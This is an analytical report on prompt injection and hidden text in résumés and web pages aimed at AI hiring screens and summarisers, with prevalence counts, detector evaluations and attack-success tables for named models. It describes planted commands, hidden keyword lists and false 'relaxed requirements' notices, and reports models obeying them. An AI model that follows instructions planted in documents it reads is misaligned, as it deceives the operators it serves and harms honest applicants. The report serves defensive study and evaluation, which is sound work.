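# Text planted to steer AI résumé screens, news summaries and scam filters: how it is done, how often it works and how to check for it

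## How text in a document can change what an AI screen or summary says

Employers, search engines and email services now give documents to language models, which may rank job applications, summarise web pages or judge whether an email is a scam. A language model is a program, trained on text, that reads a written request and any attached material and produces a written answer. Most of what it reads is untrusted text, meaning that someone other than the system's operator or user wrote it. An applicant who wants an interview or a shopkeeper who wants customers can guess that a model will read their words before a person does, or instead of one.

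Some writers use prompt injection, which is text placed in a document or web page to make a model that reads it do something other than its assigned task. Others leave the task unchanged and alter the material the model works on. Whether either method works depends on how the system handles the document between its arrival and the model's answer, which differs for résumés and web pages.

### A résumé on its way to the recruiter

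Suppose an applicant sends a two-column PDF to a company that has one post to fill. The file goes into an applicant tracking system, the software employers use to receive, store, search and filter job applications. There it may go through an AI screen, in which a language model sorts, scores or ranks the applications before a person sees them. *Job seekers are using tricks like the ‘white font’ hack* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) cites an October 2024 survey in which half the companies already used AI somewhere in hiring.

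The software must first extract the text from the file. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's hiring platform does this. The program converts every résumé to PDF and collects the text stored in the file, along with the position of each piece on the page. It also makes an image of each page and runs optical character recognition, which reads letters from an image, but only on areas with no stored text. It then combines the text from both sources and puts the columns into reading order, a step that about a fifth of résumés need. The result is a single sequence of numbered lines.

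Parsing then sorts that text into fields. In Alibaba's system, a small language model picks out contact details, jobs and education. For long job descriptions, it returns only line numbers, and ordinary code copies the lines, so the model cannot reword them. A last check discards any job whose employer and title do not appear in the document's text. This catches jobs the model invents, but not those an applicant invents in hidden type, because hidden type is part of the document's text.

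*Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026) describes a system in which a language model also reduces the job advertisement to much the same fields as the résumé, in English, and makes a separate list of literal keywords such as certificates and machine names. For example, a French advertisement for a "Conducteur PL" becomes a search for a heavy goods vehicle driver. The software can then compare the résumé and the advertisement by shared words and by closeness of meaning.

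A model may also score the candidates directly. The experiments in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) used such a request. It tells the model to act as an expert recruiter, supplies the job posting and ten résumés as raw text, and asks the model to rank all ten without ties and justify each rank in two or three sentences. The model receives its instructions in the same message as the documents from ten strangers.

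After the screening, a recruiter gets a ranked list and opens as many applications as time allows. Postgrad Australia, a careers site, warns applicants that some recruiters will see the extracted text as well as the designed page, and that a pasted job advertisement is hard to miss in that text.

A product may not have all of these steps, and the differences matter to buyers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that parsing discards many bare commands because they belong in no field, while a hidden skill passes into the skills field. They did not test this on a working screen, but it fits the designs above. If they are right, a system that gives the model whole résumés is more exposed to commands than one that gives it parsed fields.

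### A web page on its way to a summary

In the second, shorter route, a user opens a page and asks the browser's assistant to summarize it. The site's server has sent much more than the visible page. Its response includes headers, which are technical lines for the browser, and HTML, the code from which the browser draws the page, including programmers' comments and descriptive labels. The assistant's software passes some version of this response to the model with the user's request, and the user reads the answer.

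The version of a web page that a tool passes to the model affects how often the model follows planted instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) compared four versions: the raw response, the HTML, plain text with the code stripped out, and a snapshot of the page as the browser renders it. Models followed the planted instruction most often with plain text, in 3.9% of runs, compared with 1.1% for HTML. Their explanation is that the code carries clues that a passage was never meant for display, and without the code the passage looks like ordinary prose.

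A search assistant has an extra first step, choosing which pages to fetch, so a page that the search never returns cannot influence the answer. The last check is the user rather than a recruiter, and the user very likely asked for a summary to avoid reading the page.

### Why the model can take a document's words for its task

On both routes the software combines the operator's instructions and the stranger's document into one text. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who publishes under that name, uses a recruiter's system as his example in a December 2025 essay, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The developer thinks of "score this CV" as the instruction and the CV as data, but the model doesn't separate the two. It repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from everything before it. An instruction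 inside the CV therefore affects that prediction in the same way as the recruiter's instruction does.

The telephone network once had a similar problem. It carried control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes the fix, a new system in the 1980s that sent commands down a separate channel, where whistling could not reach them.

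A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's message and outside material as one text, with markers labelling each part. It should use the outside material without obeying it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of which part is which. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal states, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. Then they gave the model text whose style contradicted its label. The internal states mostly matched the style, so words that sounded like a user's registered as a user's even when labelled as outside material. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

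There is disagreement over whether this can be fixed. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) also treat the missing separation between instructions and data as the root cause. They propose building that separation into the model by giving data tokens a different internal form from instruction tokens. Models they trained this way did better on standard injection tests. David C thinks the problem may never be fully fixed. His standard is the database, where a well-written query ensures that the machine never executes a submitted value as a command, and better test scores don't provide that guarantee. On either view, a buyer can expect a current model to keep to its task most of the time, but nobody can promise that it always will. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* describes training models to distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions, with automated monitoring as a further layer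 of protection.

### Why a person may not see what the software extracts

A person reads the displayed page, while the software reads text extracted from the file, and the two can differ. In the familiar case of white text on a white page, a person sees nothing, but extraction software still collects the letters with the rest of the text. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) places the weakness at this extraction step, before the model processes anything. The difference is greater on web pages, where headers and comments never appear on screen. Khodayari and colleagues found about 70% of planted instructions in places of that kind.

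Different programs can also extract different text from the same file. In *PhantomLint*, Murray (2025) found text that a common PDF tool skipped but ChatGPT picked up. An employer who checks files with one program and screens them with another may therefore not see the same text as the model receives.

Hidden text doesn't prove bad intent. Google's spam policies for web search forbid text that a site hides solely to manipulate search engines, but they allow fold-out menus and text meant for blind people's screen readers.

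### Three kinds of manipulation

Instruction injection means placing a command to the model in a document. An applicant might hide a sentence in a résumé that tells the screen to recommend him. This can work only if the sentence reaches a model that follows written instructions and that model treats it as part of its task.

Data injection hides content that contains no command, such as a list of software skills that the job advertisement mentions but the applicant lacks. Zhang and colleagues class this as a form of prompt injection, though the model may be doing exactly what its operator asked with false information. It also works on a plain keyword search, which will count the hidden words too. This is the common kind in hiring. Zhang and colleagues detected hidden manipulation in roughly 1% of résumés, and more than nine in ten of those contained no command.

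Planted content is false or slanted material that someone publishes openly so that AI tools will find and repeat it. For example, a company might publish a product comparison under another name and rank its own product first. Because none of the text is hidden, comparing the displayed page with the extracted text will show no discrepancy. The method works best in a data void, a question on which so few reliable pages exist that a single page can dominate the answer.

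### Where the tricks came from

Data injection is by far the oldest of the hidden kinds. Website owners stuffed pages with keywords to climb the search rankings, and Google still lists white text on a white background as an abuse. According to a Washington Post article that Postgrad Australia quotes, some job seekers were using white type "decades ago" to appear in recruiters' searches on job boards. Ogolini (2022), in *I Had To Reject The Application*, found the trick "re-circulating" on Twitter at the start of November 2022, some weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. So the Post was describing a revival when it reported the trick in 2023 as a way to fool automatic résumé sorters. Schneier on Security's *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font* (2023) called the idea clever but doubted that it would get many people a job, since somebody would eventually notice the missing skills.

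Instruction injection became possible only with models that follow instructions, and the term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In March 2023 a researcher named Riedl put white text on his own web page and got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to return false information about him. Murray regards this as the first warning about hidden prompts in documents. The same year, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named the wider problem indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text where a model will process it instead of prompting the model directly. The paper showed that the Bing assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page was open, acted on words that the user could not see. It also warned of false summaries of documents, emails and search results. Its evidence was a set of demonstrations, which show that such attacks can work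 but not how often they do. In 2025 hidden notes asking AI reviewers for favourable verdicts turned up in academic papers, including some that the machine-learning conference ICML had accepted.

Demonstrations from 2023 are a poor guide to how a current product behaves. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that early models often obeyed a plain command on a web page and that newer ones do so less often. It also reports that the attacks that still work resemble the plausible stories scammers use to deceive people.

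### From attempt to harm

How often planted text works can be measured in at least four ways, one for each step in the process. The first is the attempt rate, the share of documents or pages that contain an attempted manipulation. Only some of those attempts reach the model, and that share is the second measure. The third is the share of attempts reaching the model that change its output in the intended direction. Researchers call this the attack success rate, and the definition of success varies by study. The fourth is the share of changed outputs that change a decision or harm anyone, which only some do.

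The following figures are invented. A company receives 10,000 applications for fifty posts, 200 for each.

| Link | Invented rate | Applications left |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant attempts manipulation | 1% | 100 |
| Planted text reaches the model | 60% | 60 |
| Model's score changes as intended | 50% | 30 |
| Changed score alters the shortlist | 20% | 6 |

A laboratory would report the 50% for the same screen in which the company sees six altered outcomes in 10,000 applications, or 0.06%. Both figures are correct. The laboratory's is higher because the researcher puts planted text into every test document and delivers it straight to the model, which sets the first two links to 100%, and because the test stops before the fourth link.

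Even a rate of 0.06% can be a problem. If the six cases are for six different jobs, six of the fifty shortlists include someone who should not be there. If the shortlists have a fixed length, each of those people has taken an honest applicant's place. For web pages, it makes more sense to count each time a page is read, rather than each page, because one planted page may feed many summaries.

Multiplying the rates works only if each one is measured on the cases that passed the previous step, and published rates seldom are. Applicants who hide text may be weaker than average, in which case a higher score will often still leave them below the cutoff. The reported success rate also depends on how success is defined. It will be higher if a rise of one place in a ranking counts than if only first place does, even though moving from eighth to seventh won't get an applicant an interview.

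Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic of the staffing firm ManpowerGroup said that white text works and might account for 10% or 15% of the variability between accepted and rejected résumés, a remark that Quiroz-Gutierrez repeats. This is an executive's estimate of influence and cannot be converted into a number of changed decisions. The résumé data of Zhang and colleagues provide an attempt rate but do not show who got an interview, and the researchers chose not to test the hidden text on live hiring systems.

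## Finding hidden text in résumés and counting it

Most of the evidence on how often job applicants plant text in résumés comes from companies that handle résumés in bulk. The most detailed count is by Zhang and colleagues, who searched 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting software company, for text that a person looking at the page would not see. USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, accepted the paper for 2026. One of the researchers works at hireEZ, which now runs both of the study's detectors in its products.

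The résumés came in two sets. A product that matches applicants to jobs supplied 83,277 of them, about 5,000 a month from July 2024 to November 2025. Several applicant tracking systems supplied the other 113,405, which date from July 2019 to December 2025. The earliest of these are from a time when few employers could have used a language model to read applications.

### Two ways to detect hidden text

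Both detectors look for differences between the displayed page and the text that software extracts from the file.

The first, the Hybrid Cascade Detector, starts by applying fixed rules to each piece of text in the PDF. It flags text that is smaller than about four points, close to the background in colour, or placed where the page looks blank when displayed. Only about 2% of résumés contain flagged text. A language model then reads only the flagged passages and decides whether each is an attempt at manipulation or a formatting accident.

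The second, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, turns every page into an image, extracts the text separately, and gives both to a model that can read images. The model lists any text missing from the images and judges whether someone hid it on purpose. Because this detector doesn't rely on written rules, it can catch hiding methods that no rule covers. On long documents, though, the model sometimes overlooks hidden text or reports visible text as hidden.

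The researchers ran both detectors on the matching product's résumés, and both returned a result for 62,029. The other quarter dropped out, mainly because the page comparison ran out of time on very long or crowded documents. Both detectors cleared 61,151 résumés, or 98.6%. This is weak evidence that they agree, because two detectors that flagged as many résumés as these did, but at random, would both clear 97.8%. The flagged résumés are a better test. At least one detector flagged 878, and both flagged 517 of those, or 59%.

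Reviewers then checked samples by hand. They counted a case as real if the text was where the detector had reported it, a reader could hardly see it, and it looked like a deliberate attempt to influence a screen. They checked 100 of the 517, and all were real. Of the 276 résumés that only the rule-based detector had flagged, they checked 100 and confirmed 60. The rest were mostly decorative text, leftover watermarks from file converters and odd headers or footers. They checked all 85 that only the page comparison had flagged and confirmed 41. In many of the others, the model had reported text that wasn't there.

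These checks give each detector's precision, the share of flagged items that contain what it is meant to detect. For the rule-based detector, the 517 shared cases plus 60% of the other 276 make about 683 real cases among 793 flagged. The same data give a rough estimate of recall, the share of real cases that a detector finds. The two detectors together found about 724 real cases, and the table shows how many of those each one found. True recall is lower if both detectors missed some cases.

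| | Rule-based detector | Page comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of 62,029 résumés | 793 | 602 |
| Precision | 86.1% | 92.7% |
| Share of the 724 known cases found | 94% | 77% |
| Average time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.82 seconds |
| Average model cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |

For the full collection, the page comparison would have cost about $2,680 and taken 1,380 hours of processing, compared with $20 and 75 hours for the rules. The researchers therefore used only the rule-based detector for their main count. Cost matters less for an employer with 10,000 applications, which would pay about $134 for the page comparison. If it used the rules instead, it should expect about one in seven flagged résumés to be a false alarm.

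### What the full count found

The rule-based detector flagged 2,030 résumés, 993 from the matching product (1.19%) and 1,037 from the tracking systems (0.91%). A language model then sorted the hidden passages by type. Data injection, meaning hidden content without a command, made up 90.5% of the matching-product group and 95.7% of the tracking-system group. Applicants most often hid lists of skills, but some hid work experience, certificates or requirements copied from the job advertisement.

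That leaves about 94 résumés with commands in the first set and 45 in the second. The total of 139 is 7 in every 10,000 résumés. This figure probably needs little correction for false alarms, since decorative text and watermarks rarely contain commands. About 60% of the commands combined several known techniques, and 28% were simple requests for a favourable verdict. None was the kind that researchers generate by computer search, which usually looks like gibberish, so the applicants seem to have used wording that anyone could write or copy.

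Commands were more frequent in the newer set, at about 11 per 10,000 résumés against 4 in the tracking-system set. Zhang and colleagues see this as a possible sign of growth. But the comparison can't show how fast commands are spreading now, because the two sets come from different sources and the tracking-system set includes years when there were hardly any models for a command to influence.

Hidden text turned up in every large group of applicants. Technology workers accounted for the most cases, mainly because there were so many of them. Their rate in the matching set was 1.26%, close to the average. People with master's degrees had slightly higher rates than people with bachelor's degrees in both sets. People with doctorates had the lowest rates, based on only seven cases in one set and five in the other. The differences are too small to help an employer guess who has hidden text, and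 the researchers warn against using them to screen people.

### How firm the 1% is

Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound because any detector misses some cases. But false alarms also inflate the count. If the 86.1% precision holds for all 2,030 flagged résumés, about 1,750 were flagged correctly and the rate falls to 0.89%. The reviewers measured precision only on the matching product's résumés, so this correction is less certain for the others.

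Among the 62,029 résumés that both detectors processed, the rule-based one raised about 110 false alarms and missed 41 real cases that the page comparison caught. Correcting for both lowers the rate in that group from 1.28% to 1.17%.

To look for hidden text that both detectors had missed, reviewers read 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both had cleared, and found none. This is reassuring, but 100 is a small sample for a rare event. If 3% of the cleared résumés contained hidden text, a random hundred would still include none about one time in twenty, so by the usual statistical standard the check cannot rule out a rate that high. At 3%, the detectors would have missed about 1,800 résumés with hidden text, two and a half times as many as they found. The true rate among all the résumés, flagged and cleared, could therefore be anywhere from 1.2% to about 4%.

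The rate could be near 4% only if two quite different detectors missed the same text most of the time, which seems unlikely. About 1% is still the best estimate, but the true rate could be higher or lower. An employer that wants to know what its own detector misses can repeat the check on a larger sample. Reviewers would have to read about 3,000 cleared résumés and find no hidden text to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%.

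The count also doesn't show how many applicants meant to deceive. The reviewers judged intent from the text alone, and nobody contacted the applicants. In Duke University's announcement of the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, says some applicants may have used templates without knowing that these already contained hidden text. The count doesn't show whether the text helped anyone, either.

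### Whether the practice is growing

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract, and repeat in their conclusion, that the prevalence of résumés with hidden text has "increased noticeably over the past one to two years". But their own measurements show a jump in 2024 and then a decline.

In the tracking-system set, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, rose to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The matching product's rate also fell, from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. Single-month rates in that set are unreliable because, with roughly 5,000 résumés a month, chance alone can move a rate of 1.2% to 0.9% or 1.5%.

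The estimated number of such résumés did grow. The researchers calculated it by multiplying each month's rate by the total number of résumés in the matching product. According to Kingery, it rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025, and the announcement describes the trend as accelerating. But if the rate fell by a third over that period, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. Most of the growth therefore came from more résumés passing through one company's product. An employer with the same rates and a steady flow of applications would have seen fewer cases in late 2025 than in 2024.

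The growing number of flagged files matters to the people who review them, but it isn't evidence that the average applicant has become more likely to hide text.

The researchers suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise in 2024 and that fear of being caught caused the fall, but they tested neither idea. A change in the mix of applicants could have a similar effect, since the tracking systems receive varying numbers of résumés from job boards, careers sites and staff referrals. Before 2023, when the likely target was a keyword search, at least 0.6% of résumés already contained hidden text, so only part of today's 1% can be a response to language models.

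### Why ordinary detectors do badly on résumés

Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors of prompt injection on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text that reviewers had confirmed. PromptArmor found 7 of the 100 and PromptGuard found 5, and about half of the résumés each flagged were false alarms. DataSentinel found 87, but it flagged more than 9,000 résumés in total, so its precision was 0.9%.

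The first two scored low partly because they search for commands, and only about ten of the hundred résumés would have contained one. Even a perfect command detector would have found only about 10% of the résumés. Software that sees only the extracted text can't tell a hidden list of programming languages from a visible one. The test also can't measure how much better the study's own detectors are, because the 100 positive cases were résumés that both had already flagged.

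A study at the job site Indeed suggests that ordinary detectors also perform poorly on commands. Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026), in *RAPIDS*, tested several on 1,945 real résumés, 168 of which contained commands that the researchers had confirmed by hand. Three small off-the-shelf models each found 6% or fewer of these. A fourth found 67%, but only 22% of the résumés it flagged contained commands. A simple list of 35 forbidden phrases found 37% and raised no false alarms.

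Augey and colleagues generated 10,000 commands, planted them in real résumés and used these to train one of the weak models further. The share of commands it found rose from 2% to 89%. They then lowered its threshold so that it flagged more résumés, and had a larger model check only the flagged ones. The best version of this setup had 98% precision and 98% recall. The commands that the small model had missed at its normal threshold were short and undisguised, often a single sentence in a long document.

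The 98% precision depends on how common the attempts are. In this test, about one résumé in twelve contained a command, and the system wrongly flagged 3 of the 1,777 honest ones. If only 1 in 10,000 résumés contained a command, the same error rate would produce about 1,700 false alarms and 98 correct detections per million résumés. The real number of false alarms could well be smaller, because three errors give only a rough rate and the honest résumés came from a monitoring system that looks for suspicious ones. A buyer given a precision figure by a vendor should still ask what share of the test files contained an attempt.

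### What other companies have counted

Indeed's monitoring system samples 5% of the résumés uploaded each day and uses a language model to flag suspected commands. From this, Augey and colleagues estimate that at least about 0.01% of résumés, or 1 in 10,000, contain an attempt.

Two more figures come from The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times report. Greenhouse, whose hiring software processes about 300 million applications a year, estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. ManpowerGroup, a staffing firm, said it detects hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI.

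| Who counted | What they counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Hidden text that looks manipulative | 196,682 résumés, 2019–2025 | 1.03% flagged, about 0.9% after correction |
| Zhang and colleagues | Hidden commands only | The same résumés | About 0.07% |
| Augey and colleagues | Commands | A 5% sample of Indeed's daily uploads | At least 0.01% |
| Greenhouse | Résumés with "a trick" | Résumés it reviewed in early 2025 | 1% |
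| ManpowerGroup | Hidden text | About a million AI-scanned résumés a year | About 10% |

The rates in the first four rows differ mostly because each company counted different things. Commands have been counted separately only at hireEZ and Indeed, and they are rare at both. The hireEZ rate is seven times Indeed's, but Indeed's is a minimum, and a job site open to everyone receives different applicants from a product for corporate recruiters. At these rates, a company with 10,000 applications would expect between one and seven with a hidden command.

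ManpowerGroup's 10% is harder to explain. The firm describes it as hidden text, which may include the kinds of watermarks and formatting accidents that Zhang and colleagues filtered out. That can explain only part of the gap, because even the visual rules alone flagged only about 2% of hireEZ's résumés. ManpowerGroup's applicants may hide text more often, or the firm may scan only files that already look suspicious. Without a published method or a hand check, its figure is weak evidence about other employers.

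All of these counts can miss text in unusual places. The Star describes an applicant who put more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a portrait photo. A detector that starts from the words on the page could easily miss that code.

### Why a survey found 41%

A much larger number has circulated since November 2025, when Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025) reported that 41% of job seekers admitted to using prompt injections. The figure comes from the 1,200 US job seekers in a four-country survey. Of those who had not used the tactic, 52% said they were considering it, so 72% of the US sample had either used it or were considering it.

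The same company had estimated a rate of 1% in the résumés on its own platform that year. Both numbers could be accurate, because the survey figure is a share of people who say they have ever used the trick, while the platform figure is a share of résumés. An applicant who tried it once and then sent forty ordinary résumés would be a "yes" in the survey, but only one of their 41 résumés would contain hidden text.

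This difference explains only part of the gap. If everyone sends the same number of applications and 41% of people hide text, each of them would have to do so in only about one application in forty for 1% of résumés to contain it. The one detailed case in The Star is a recent graduate who sent about 60 ordinary applications, learned of the trick, and then used it in roughly 30 more, a third of her total. If she were typical, a 1% rate among résumés would mean that about 3% of applicants had tried it. Even the 4% rate that the hireEZ hand check could not rule out would mean only about 12%.

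The rest of the gap probably comes from the survey. Greenhouse's announcement defines prompt injections as "hidden text designed to bypass AI filters" but does not give the survey question or the period it covered. Respondents may have understood the question broadly. UNLEASH's *Greenhouse*, a trade-press article about the survey, reports that nearly half of the candidates who use AI tools in their job search say they do so to get past automated filters. Someone who had asked a chatbot to work a job advertisement's keywords into the visible text of a résumé might well have answered yes to a question about prompts and filters.

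Surveys in which job seekers admit to misconduct also vary widely with the wording and the sample. Monster's *The Credibility Gap* reports that 13% of 1,002 US job seekers admitted in January 2026 to lying on their résumés. Two months later, 93% of the 1,500 job seekers in a GCheck survey said they had embellished or lied at some point in the hiring process (*93% of Job Seekers Lie During the Hiring Process*, 2026). If the Monster and Greenhouse figures were both right, hiding text in a file would be three times as common as lying on a résumé. Greenhouse and GCheck also sell products that help employers check applicants, so they may benefit from high figures.

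The breakdown by industry is another reason to doubt the 41% figure. *Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters* (Paoli, 2025) reports the highest share in IT, at 65%, followed by banking or finance, at 54%, but the résumés from hireEZ show no such peak among technology workers. Counts of actual résumés are the better guide to how many files with hidden text a screen will have to handle, and the 41% is at most a sign that many applicants have heard of the trick.

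Greenhouse's *The 2026 AI in Hiring Report* also found that 22% of US hiring managers, or about 98 of the 446 in the sample, said they had caught applicants hiding prompts in résumés. This result is as consistent with a low attempt rate as with a high one. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, a manager who properly checks 25 of them has a 22% chance of finding at least one.

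## Testing whether hidden text changes a hiring decision

A researcher can test whether hidden text helps an applicant by giving a language model the same résumé with and without the text and comparing the results. Applicants' stories of getting interviews after using the trick can't show this, because nobody knows how the same person would have fared without it. Published tests of this kind report attack success rates from about 7% to nearly 100%, partly because the models differ and partly because the researchers built their tests differently.

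### What a fair test needs

Only the planted text should differ between the two versions. The job description, the request to the model and any competing résumés must stay the same. Even then, the model's answer can change for reasons unrelated to the planted text.

One reason is that a language model usually picks each word partly at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how much. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely word, yet answers to identical requests can still differ. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) allowed for this by sending each résumé to each model 20 times at temperature 0. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of chatbots' résumé ratings, found that reliability "varied dramatically" between models. If a researcher runs each version of a résumé only once, some of the labels that rise would have risen without the hidden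 text.

Models also react to harmless changes. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote up each one's qualifications in five ways. Some versions were wordier or smoother, some used paragraphs instead of bullet points, and some had the layout errors that text extraction leaves behind. A program checked that the facts stayed the same. Six small open models scored each résumé on its own. When the researchers compared candidates in pairs, between 29% and 46% of the results changed with the presentation, counting moves into or out of a tie. For two simple word-matching programs, only 4% and 5% of the results changed.

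Planted text also makes a résumé longer and messier, so a model this sensitive might change its label for that reason alone. The best control is a third version of the résumé, with harmless text of the same length in the same place. In an invented example, the label rises for 20 of 100 résumés with planted text and for 12 of 100 with harmless text. The planted words then account for about 8 of the 20, and a reported success rate of 20% would be more than double their real effect.

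A test that compares résumés with one another must also shuffle their order. Roy and colleagues showed four models pairs of résumés in both orders, and all four picked the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of the models picked it less than half the time when it came first.

The difference in quality between the candidates matters too. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a capable model will pick a far better candidate whatever the other résumés contain, while a choice between equals is hard to tell from random noise. In the paper's hiring test, the best candidate therefore met all three job criteria (education, experience and skills) and every rival met exactly two. The researchers then added text to one rival's résumé. Across hiring, online shopping and paper review, such additions often swayed the models, including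 Gemini 3 Pro. However, some additions were invented degrees or employers, and a model that prefers those may be judging correctly from false information.

Finally, the researcher has to define success. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from one engineering résumé, its average score from the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72 to 59.5. But when asked for a yes-or-no decision, the model shortlisted both versions every time. A test would therefore record an effect here if it counted changed scores, but not if it counted changed decisions. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) counts a higher score as a success only if it rises by more than 10 points out of 100, which excludes small fluctuations. However, the paper's screener is a simple program that imitates a model obeying instructions, so its success rates can't be used to estimate those for real models.

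### One candidate at a time, with three labels

The widest comparison of models is by Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*. They collected 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job advertisements, matched each profile with jobs it resembled, and drew 150 job-candidate pairs at random. A model read one advertisement and one profile and labelled the pair "not a match", "potential match" or "strong match". The researchers then added planted text, repeated the request and counted any rise in the label as a successful attack.

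They tried four kinds of text:

- a command to treat the candidate as a strong match
- a list of keywords from the job advertisement
- an invented work history built around those keywords
- a false notice that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements

The researchers put each text in four places in the profile. They tested nine models, three of them at two levels of reasoning (the working a model writes out before it answers), which made twelve settings in total. The table gives the success rates for eight of these settings, averaged over the four places.

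| Model and setting | Command | Keywords | Invented experience | False notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | 32.5% | 22.5% | 46.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 23.3% | 14.3% | 32.8% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
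| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 82.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

No model did best against every type of planted text. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest attack success rate for commands, GPT-4o Mini for keywords, GPT-5 Mini with high reasoning for invented experience, and Claude 3.5 Haiku for false notices. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model that resists one type will resist the others.

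Applicants who hide text mostly hide lists of skills, so keyword lists are the closest match to real use. In ten of the twelve settings, keywords raised the label for only 7% to 23% of candidates. They could still do harm in practice, because the test left out the keyword search that many hiring products also run.

False notices worked best on most models, but they were much longer than the commands and also included requests for the top label. A shorter notice without those requests might have worked less well.

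The researchers hid the text with web-page code and gave the model both the code and the words. An applicant tracking system would probably remove that code from a PDF or never receive it. Without the code, the planted text might work better, as it did on web pages, or the extraction software might drop the text altogether.

### Why reasoning made such a difference

Attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded 21% of the time on average with high reasoning and 95% with minimal reasoning. Mu and colleagues suggest that the high rates may be due to OpenAI's safety training for the GPT-5 family, which focuses on whether an answer is harmful. A label such as "strong match" doesn't look harmful. But GPT-5 Mini had the same training at both settings, so the training can't explain the gap between them.

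Reasoning helped other models much less. It lowered the average rate from 46% to 35% for Qwen3 8B, and a higher reasoning setting lowered it only from 30% to 29% for OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 120B. A buyer should still find out which setting a product uses, because a vendor can save time and money by choosing a low one.

The study's way of counting successes also makes some models look safer than they are. A candidate already labeled "strong match" can't rise, so attacks have less room to succeed on a model that gives that label often. In a separate comparison of 463 pairs, a small DeepSeek model gave 34% of candidates the top label without any planted text, so the success rate of attacks on it could hardly exceed 66%. Qwen3 8B without reasoning gave the top label to 19%, which caps the rate at about 81%. The false notices reached 81%, so they probably raised nearly every candidate who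 could rise.

### How much of the effect could be noise

Mu and colleagues ran the models at their default temperatures and do not mention repeating the clean runs. Without repeats, nobody can tell how many labels would have risen by chance.

Their lowest figures set a rough limit on how many of the increases could be due to chance. With keywords, GPT-4o Mini's labels rose for 6.6% of candidates. Unless the keywords harmed some candidates, chance alone could not have raised the labels of many more than that. Chance might therefore explain all of the 6.6%, but very little of the 97.5% whose labels rose with false notices on the same model. The same reasoning puts the limit between 7% and 23% for most of the other settings.

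The two GPT-5 settings with minimal reasoning offer no such check, because every kind of text scored at least 82%. Oddly, a bare list of keywords worked about as well as a command. A run with harmless words inside the same web code would show whether the models responded to what the planted text said or just to the clutter it added.

Disagreement between models is easier to see. When three models labelled the same 463 pairs without planted text, all three gave the same label only 21% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.08. The small DeepSeek model accepted 80% of candidates as potential or strong matches, Qwen3 8B 46% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20%, so an honest applicant's prospects depended heavily on which model the employer used. Newer models also disagree. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) found that three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.1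 and GPT-5.2, differed in their final judgments on 39% of résumés.

People did little better. Mu and colleagues asked three people with experience hiring for software and machine-learning jobs to judge 61 pairs. All three chose the same label for 20 pairs, with a kappa of 0.12. Even on the simpler choice between accept and reject, they all agreed on only 25 pairs, with a kappa of 0.17. Because most candidates had no agreed right answer, the study defines success as a change in the model's own label rather than a wrong answer.

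All three people rejected 19 of the candidates. Without planted text, the models also rejected 94.7% of them. With it, the models upgraded 42.2% of them to potential or strong matches, averaged over all models, texts and positions. Disagreement about borderline cases can't explain that result. But the sample is small, and the average includes the two GPT-5 settings with minimal reasoning, which alone raise the study's overall success rate from 31% to 41%.

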